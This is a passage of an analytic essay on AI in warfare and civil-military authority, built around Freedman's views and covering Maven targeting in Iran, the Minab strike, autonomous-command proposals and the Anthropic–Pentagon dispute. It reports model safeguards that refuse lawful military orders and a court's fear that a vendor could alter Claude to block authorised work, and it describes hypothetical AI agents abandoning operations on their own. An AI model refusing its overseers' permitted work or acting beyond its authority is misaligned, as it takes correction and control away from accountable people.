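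Later events have mostly supported him. American strikes resumed in late May, and in July Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) concluded that the United States had not achieved its central objectives. In November, Schmitt wrote in *The Iran War* (2026) that the United States had won nearly every military engagement but was losing the war.

It would be unfair to blame AI for this. A slower bombing campaign with the same aims would probably have failed too, and Arquilla lists several that did, including those in Korea and Vietnam. People also made the decision to go to war, and they had good information. In *Good Wars, Bad Wars, and Stupid Wars*, Freedman (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the director of national intelligence had told President Trump that killing Iran's supreme leader would probably bring in a more hard-line regime, and that Iran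 would rush to close the strait.

Speed did affect that decision, though. Freedman writes that Trump was persuaded the war would end too quickly for the closure of the strait to matter. If so, confidence in fast strikes gave him a reason to dismiss a correct forecast, and a better forecast from a machine might have made no difference. Freedman suggests that leaders who are offered a quick and easy victory should ask why the planners are so certain and what will happen if they are wrong.

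Freedman grants that a swift operation sometimes works. When American forces raided Caracas in January 2026 and abducted the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, the means at least matched the limited aim.

### Approving hundreds of targets a day

Much of the speed in Iran came from Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes what Maven can do with Claude, an Anthropic language model that the Pentagon has since barred in a dispute over how the military may use it. Commanders can ask for a list of radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. The system proposes which unit should strike, from what direction and with which weapon. Afterwards it reviews damage reports and produces a new list,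 all within minutes. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* adds that some of Maven's tools estimate the likely harm to civilians.

According to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and when. He said AI did in seconds work that had taken hours or days. His assurance covers the first half of Freedman's phrase, "what to attack", but not "why".

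Arquilla doubts that those final decisions amounted to much. He puts the average in the opening weeks at about 500 targets a day, or just under three minutes for each. The official total gives an average of about 340 a day, or a little over four minutes each. Both calculations assume that officers considered one target at a time, around the clock, but several people can work in parallel, and staff may have studied many of the targets long before the war. The time pressure is more serious for targets that appear during the fighting. Shanahan said these can go from discovery to a senior commander's approval in less than ten minutes. He also said that if commanders press for ever more targets, reviewers may start rubber-stamping them.

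The worst known mistake of the campaign happened on the first day, when an American missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school. Klare says it is unclear whether AI played a part. He reports that a preliminary military assessment found the site had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error. RUSI also calls it a human error, but Arquilla calls it a "man-machine failure", because nobody checked the old data against recent satellite images.

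Whoever was to blame, a human approved the strike without knowing the most important fact about the target. An officer with a few minutes can check that a target file is complete and consistent, but will struggle to find out whether the map behind it is ten years out of date. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, wants people and machines to catch each other's mistakes. People can catch the machine's mistakes only if they have another source of information.

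Commanders can reasonably approve targets by category. A general who orders the destruction of Iran's air defence radars has decided what to attack and why, and doesn't need to consider every radar. Someone still has to check that each site really is a radar and who is nearby. If that person has neither the time nor the information to refuse, approving the strike is a formality. The share of proposed targets that reviewers rejected, and their reasons, would be better evidence of human control than Cooper's assurance.

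Arquilla says the US Air Force wants to go faster still and reach 1,000 targets an hour, which would leave under four seconds for each.

### Lacey's last order

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, thinks human review of this kind will soon be impossible. In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), he predicts that AI will entirely control at least the decisive early battles of wars after 2030. He says any country that keeps humans in the loop will lose, and so will one that keeps them "on the loop", where they watch a system that acts by itself and intervene when necessary.

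Lacey's argument assumes artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does every cognitive task at least as well as people, though he thinks a version specialised for war would be enough. He says Maven made targeting five times faster and Claude made it ten times faster again. He expects future systems to direct thousands of swarms, each with thousands of drones, and to reprogram themselves as they learn what works. He argues that if one side pauses to consult a human, the other side's machines will destroy its forces during the pause.

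People would therefore do their work beforehand. Officers and AI systems would run thousands of simulated wars and write a statement of the commander's intent, perhaps tens of thousands of pages long, which Lacey calls "humanity's last order". Once the fighting started, AI agents at every level would interpret this document and move forces accordingly. It would have to include every moral limit the commander cared about, because the machines would supply none of their own.

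He concedes that people should decide whether to start a war, because false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war. He would let systems act without authorisation only once an enemy has attacked. He also concedes that the loser of the fast phase may refuse to accept defeat, in which case soldiers will have to fight on the ground. This is close to Freedman's view of first blows.

Lacey and Freedman disagree most about what happens in between. Lacey is surely right that a force attacked at machine speed needs defences that are just as fast, and Freedman would agree. But Lacey's systems would also launch massive attacks in the first seconds, and he imagines that if losses in the Taiwan Strait were too heavy, AI agents might abandon operations there and look for better opportunities elsewhere. Abandoning the strait could mean abandoning Taiwan, a decision as political as any in Freedman's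 book. No document written before the war could anticipate every ceasefire offer or wavering ally that might affect that decision.

Freedman told the Lords that he distrusts the idea that new technologies "mandate a certain form of warfare", and Lacey's argument is a good example of that idea. Still, the history of failed opening attacks is less reassuring for a small country that might be overrun before it can adapt. Such a country may decide that automatic counter-attack is worth the risk.

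### Omand's change of mind

David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, reaches a more moderate conclusion. In 2014 he chaired a commission on drones that found nobody could program autonomous weapons to fight on land within the Geneva Conventions, because the weapons could not reliably distinguish civilians from combatants or judge whether the harm was proportionate. In *Drone warfare with a moral code*, published by Engelsberg Ideas and adapted from a talk he gave in June 2026, he writes that he has had to change his mind.

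Omand now thinks people could train an AI system to apply moral limits. A person approving a strike weighs the military effect against the likely civilian deaths, considers how reliable the intelligence is and asks whether the attack could wait. Commanders could give each of these a weight, adjust the weights as circumstances change, and let the machine apply them when there is no time for a person to decide. The system would record its reasoning, so investigators could examine it afterwards, which they can rarely do when a person decides in three seconds under fire. The commander who set the weights would be accountable for the result.

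He also argues from necessity. He says Russia and China have already fielded weapons that can kill without a human decision, and he sees no realistic prospect of a treaty to ban them. Freedman was similarly pessimistic about arms control in 2023.

Freedman would let machines decide in most of Omand's examples. Omand imagines a British or French warship in the Strait of Hormuz with seconds to stop a swarm of drones, and he also mentions Iron Dome. He acknowledges that the sea poses easier ethical problems than a crowded city. For attacks on land, the weights would have to reflect politics as well as law, since a strike that a government would accept one day might wreck negotiations the next. Someone would have to keep changing the weights, which again takes human time.

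The written record is the best part of his proposal, because it would show investigators which weights the machine had used and who had chosen them. But even with carefully chosen weights, a system using the same outdated map would have classified the school at Minab as a military building and recorded no children there.

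## Who is in charge when software enters the chain of command

Omand would hold one person, the commander who set a machine's weights, accountable for its choices. In practice, politicians, generals, junior officers and the company that wrote the software may all have helped decide what the machine does. Armed forces were arguing about how to divide authority long before they bought any AI, and Freedman's book describes many of those arguments.

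### Delegation, control and mission command

In his part of the review by Dempsey and colleagues, Raphael Cohen treats the tension between delegating and keeping control as one of the book's central themes. Commanders delegate mainly to save time, but also because communications fail and because subordinates are closer to the fighting and may "have a better grasp of the situation". They keep control because violence that nobody directs stops serving the aims of the war. Nuclear weapons strengthened that motive, since a local clash might now grow into a world war.

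Under mission command, the commander states the aim, and subordinates choose how to reach it within certain limits. This depends on subordinates understanding the purpose well enough to see when a plan no longer serves it. Brigadier Thompson's order to attack Goose Green was close to the opposite, because it came without an explanation.

Cohen thinks armies followed mission command in name only during the wars after the attacks of September 2001. Drones and secure links let senior leaders watch small units and talk to them from thousands of miles away. His example is the photograph of President Obama and his advisers watching the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011. Leaders could supervise this closely because there were only so many raids in a night. Delay also did little harm, since careless force was likely to create more insurgents. Headquarters staffs grew enormously to handle the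 work.

The war in Ukraine has pushed decisions back down the chain of command. Jamming cuts the links between headquarters and the front, and the fighting involves too many soldiers and machines over too large an area for anyone to supervise every action. Technology also gives junior troops information that only a headquarters once had. Freedman told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee about Ukrainian soldiers who used iPads to receive satellite intelligence and direct artillery.

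### Which way AI would push

Cohen thinks AI could shift authority up the chain of command through better information, or down to machines as war speeds up. He sees the same uncertainty in a possible war with China, where the nuclear danger is a reason for central control and the size of the theatre is a reason to delegate. He doesn't discuss how either shift would affect relations between politicians and generals, but Freedman's cases suggest some answers.

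With better information, a defence secretary could see the same map as the admiral and question a plan before anyone fired, which McNamara would have liked in 1962. Officers could no longer fend off questions by saying that politicians don't know the details. But politicians with live information may spend their time on individual strikes and neglect the purpose of the war. They may also overestimate how much they can see. In 1982 the British government had satellite intelligence and still didn't know how few helicopters Thompson had.

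In a faster war, politicians would have to settle the rules beforehand and could do little during the fighting except switch the system off. This is close to Huntington's model, in which civilians set the aims and stay out of operations. Freedman's objection to that model would be stronger here, because politicians learn what is achievable partly by watching a war go wrong. Generals would also lose authority, since engineers would have to turn their instructions into software.

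Delegating to a machine can be a way of keeping control at the top, even when nobody supervises the attack itself. A drone that completes its attack without a radio link follows the settings it left with more literally than a captain would follow orders. A government could change the rule on how close to a hospital drones may strike, and the change could reach a whole fleet before the next launch. The drawback is that a captain might have noticed that the rule no longer made sense.

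Most military software carries out orders without objecting first, as French soldiers once had to. Cohen notes from the book that until 1966 the French army expected soldiers to carry out orders "literally without hesitation or grumbling" and to protest only after obeying. The army then gave them a duty to protest against an order they believed illegal.

### Answering for a strike

Sometimes nobody is held responsible even when people make every decision. The military had to investigate the 2021 Kabul strike after reporters showed that it had killed ten civilians, seven of them children. In the review he wrote with colleagues, Jason Dempsey recounts that the investigation found no negligence, misconduct or poor leadership.

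Dempsey sees the strike as part of the pattern Freedman found in American air campaigns, where units "were allowed to assess their own performance". Dempsey also blames political leaders, who hardly scrutinised these operations.

A machine's recommendation could make responsibility even harder to assign. Suppose software recommends a strike on a house and ten civilians die. The officer who approved the strike relied on a system that was usually right. The analyst supplied images that were accurate on the day the satellite took them. The company that built the software tested it on data the military provided, and the general who brought it into service had read the results. Each of them can truthfully say they did their job properly.

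The standard answer, which Lord Houghton gave the Lords committee, is that the commander who authorises the machine's use remains answerable for what it does. Freedman did not address this position directly, but he told the peers not to assume that AI's problems are "different in kind" from those that confusion in war has always caused, such as troops firing on their own side.

The reply correctly identifies who must answer, but a commander who relied in good faith on a well-tested system may have done nothing punishable, and the inquiry could then end as the Kabul one did. It would help if commanders had to explain to somebody outside their own unit why the system suited that place on that day. The investigator would also need the software's records. These could be better evidence than a person's account, because software can log everything it did, while a person may leave things out to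 protect a career.

### Musk, Starlink and the officials who buy software

At the start of its 2022 invasion, Russia disabled the Viasat satellite service that Ukraine's forces used for communications. Elon Musk then supplied thousands of terminals for his Starlink network. Freedman told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that the terminals kept the Ukrainian government communicating and helped at the front.

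Musk also "developed his own foreign policy", in Freedman's words, and proposed a peace plan. When Ukraine looked able to attack into Russia, he restricted its use of Starlink for directing weapons there. At one point he seemed ready to withdraw his support because of the cost, and it took complex negotiations just to maintain it. Freedman considered Musk "a bit unique". He said Microsoft had been vital to Ukraine's cyber defences but had attracted much less attention.

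When Musk limited Ukraine's use of Starlink, he made a decision about escalation, the kind that Truman and Kennedy tried to keep their own officers from making. The decision may have been sensible, and Western governments also worried about strikes inside Russia. But a president can dismiss a general who gets such a decision wrong, as Truman did with MacArthur, and Ukraine's president had no such power over Musk.

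Freedman traced this dependence to a change in who develops technology. Early computers relied on military contracts, and until 1991 only the armed forces had satellite positioning. Now civilian companies lead and the military tries to catch up. He doubted that the British government could do enough of the work itself and favoured partnerships with companies. Officials would still have to judge what they are buying and "know the right questions to ask", including legal, ethical and political ones. Otherwise, he warned, the government may pay companies for work they would have done anyway, whether or not it serves the national interest.

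Such officials are hard to recruit. Freedman said some important technology jobs in the civil service would mean a pay cut of almost half for people from the private sector. He thought GCHQ did better because it seemed able to pay more and gave people a sense of doing something important, so they came back after making their money elsewhere.

### Freedman's review of Anthony King

Freedman returned to the companies in 2026, when he reviewed *AI, Automation, and War* by the sociologist Anthony King (2025). King argues that AI will not replace human commanders. He sees a larger change in how armed forces are organised, because civilian technologists now work inside military headquarters. He calls the result a "military-tech complex", updating President Eisenhower's phrase "military-industrial complex".

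Freedman reviewed King's book in Foreign Affairs under the title *AI, Automation, and War* (2026). In a line that the publisher uses to promote the book, he found it "refreshing" to read something "grounded in current military practices". The review's abstract focuses mainly on the social and political forces that shape military AI. It describes how military contracts started the digital revolution and how militaries now rely on companies such as Microsoft and Palantir, whose global commercial interests complicate civil-military relations. Freedman had made a similar point to the peers in 2023, when he said that Apple's concern for its Chinese market affects its attitude to encryption.

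King's thesis suits Freedman, who had long resisted the idea that technology dictates how people fight. The research drew on 126 people in three countries. Amer Alnajar, a reviewer at Kennesaw State University, admires it but thinks the evidence from Gaza creates a problem for the thesis. An Israeli system called the Gospel raised the number of targets from between 50 and 100 a year to 100 a day. At that rate, people may only approve the targets the system has selected. This is a fair objection to Freedman as well, because software that is officially a decision aid can still make most of the decision, as the pace of targeting in Iran suggested.

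### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over who sets the limits on military software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that it was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. In January the Pentagon asked to use the models for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic refused to allow their use for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It had written these limits into its contract terms and built safeguards into the models, Fortune (2026) reported.

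On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The government also designated the company a supply chain risk and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military.

The Pentagon argues that the government, not a supplier, decides how the armed forces may act within the law. Its spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the quarrel was mainly about who decides. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the military faces too much uncertainty if a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Judges raised a related worry at a hearing in May, where one of them, Neomi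 Rao, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

According to DW, Amodei agreed that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He argued that current models are too unpredictable for fully autonomous weapons and that some uses of AI would undermine democratic values. Fortune (2026) reported that he told interviewers he did not oppose such weapons in principle and knew of no user who had yet run into the limits. He also said that a private company could not keep deciding these questions and that Congress would have to decide them.

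The courts have split over the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In late August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government's action was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She wrote that the government's justification rested on a "slim" record (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation, made under a different law. The majority found that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block authorised work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). It held that weighing the risks of new technology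 was the defence secretary's responsibility (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The request was still pending in late November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it.

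Freedman's remark that a corporate leader with an agenda is "somebody else who has to be negotiated with" applies to Amodei as well as Musk. But Musk restricted service to a customer that was at war and had few alternatives, while Anthropic declared its limits to a government that could turn to other suppliers. The officers Freedman describes may argue with an order but must then obey it, as Thompson did, whereas a company is outside the chain of command and can refuse.

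The safeguards inside the models are harder to accommodate than the contract. Officers can break a contract in an emergency and argue about it afterwards, but they have no such option when software won't respond. Such a model resembles the French soldier after 1966, except that a company has decided which orders it will protest against. The Pentagon has good reason to want software whose limits it knows and no outsider can change during an operation. Testing fixed versions and keeping several suppliers would largely achieve that, and it is hard to see what the ban on contractors' unrelated business added. Anthropic has no better claim than Musk to decide what a democracy's armed forces may lawfully do, as Amodei more or less concedes.

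### Self-generated restraint and the Geneva talks

Freedman told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee in 2023 that he was not optimistic about arms control for autonomous weapons. He said war pushes armies to break such limits, and pointed to the number of mines in Ukraine after years of enthusiasm for getting rid of them. It is also hard to define what to ban. Nobody would want to stop a robot that probes roadside bombs, and a reconnaissance drone may use much the same guidance technology as one carrying grenades. Soldiers and volunteers also improvise weapons that no government ordered. The problem negotiators are working on may already be months out of date, and it would be difficult to bring in China, "let alone Russia".

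Freedman concluded that restraints "will have to be self-generated". Countries would have to work out what they did not want to do and "hope that others are thinking in similar ways". He still wanted them to apply existing humanitarian law, which he thought worked best as broad principles.

On 21 November 2026, the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to start drafting an international instrument on autonomous weapons over the next two years (The Brussels Times, *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, 2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement does not settle whether any rules will be binding (Farge, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026). The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a deal. Brazil's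 ambassador said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

Freedman was too gloomy when he told the peers that this work had lost momentum, since most of the countries involved now want a treaty. His doubts about a reliable agreement have held up better. Farge reports that some observers and former military officials want countries to consider negotiating outside the convention. Campaigners won the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines that way. The ban led many countries to destroy their stocks, but Russia never joined and has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine.

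Self-imposed restraint has its own weakness, because a government that sets its own limit can also drop it. The Pentagon said it did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, but it would not let a supplier hold it to that position.
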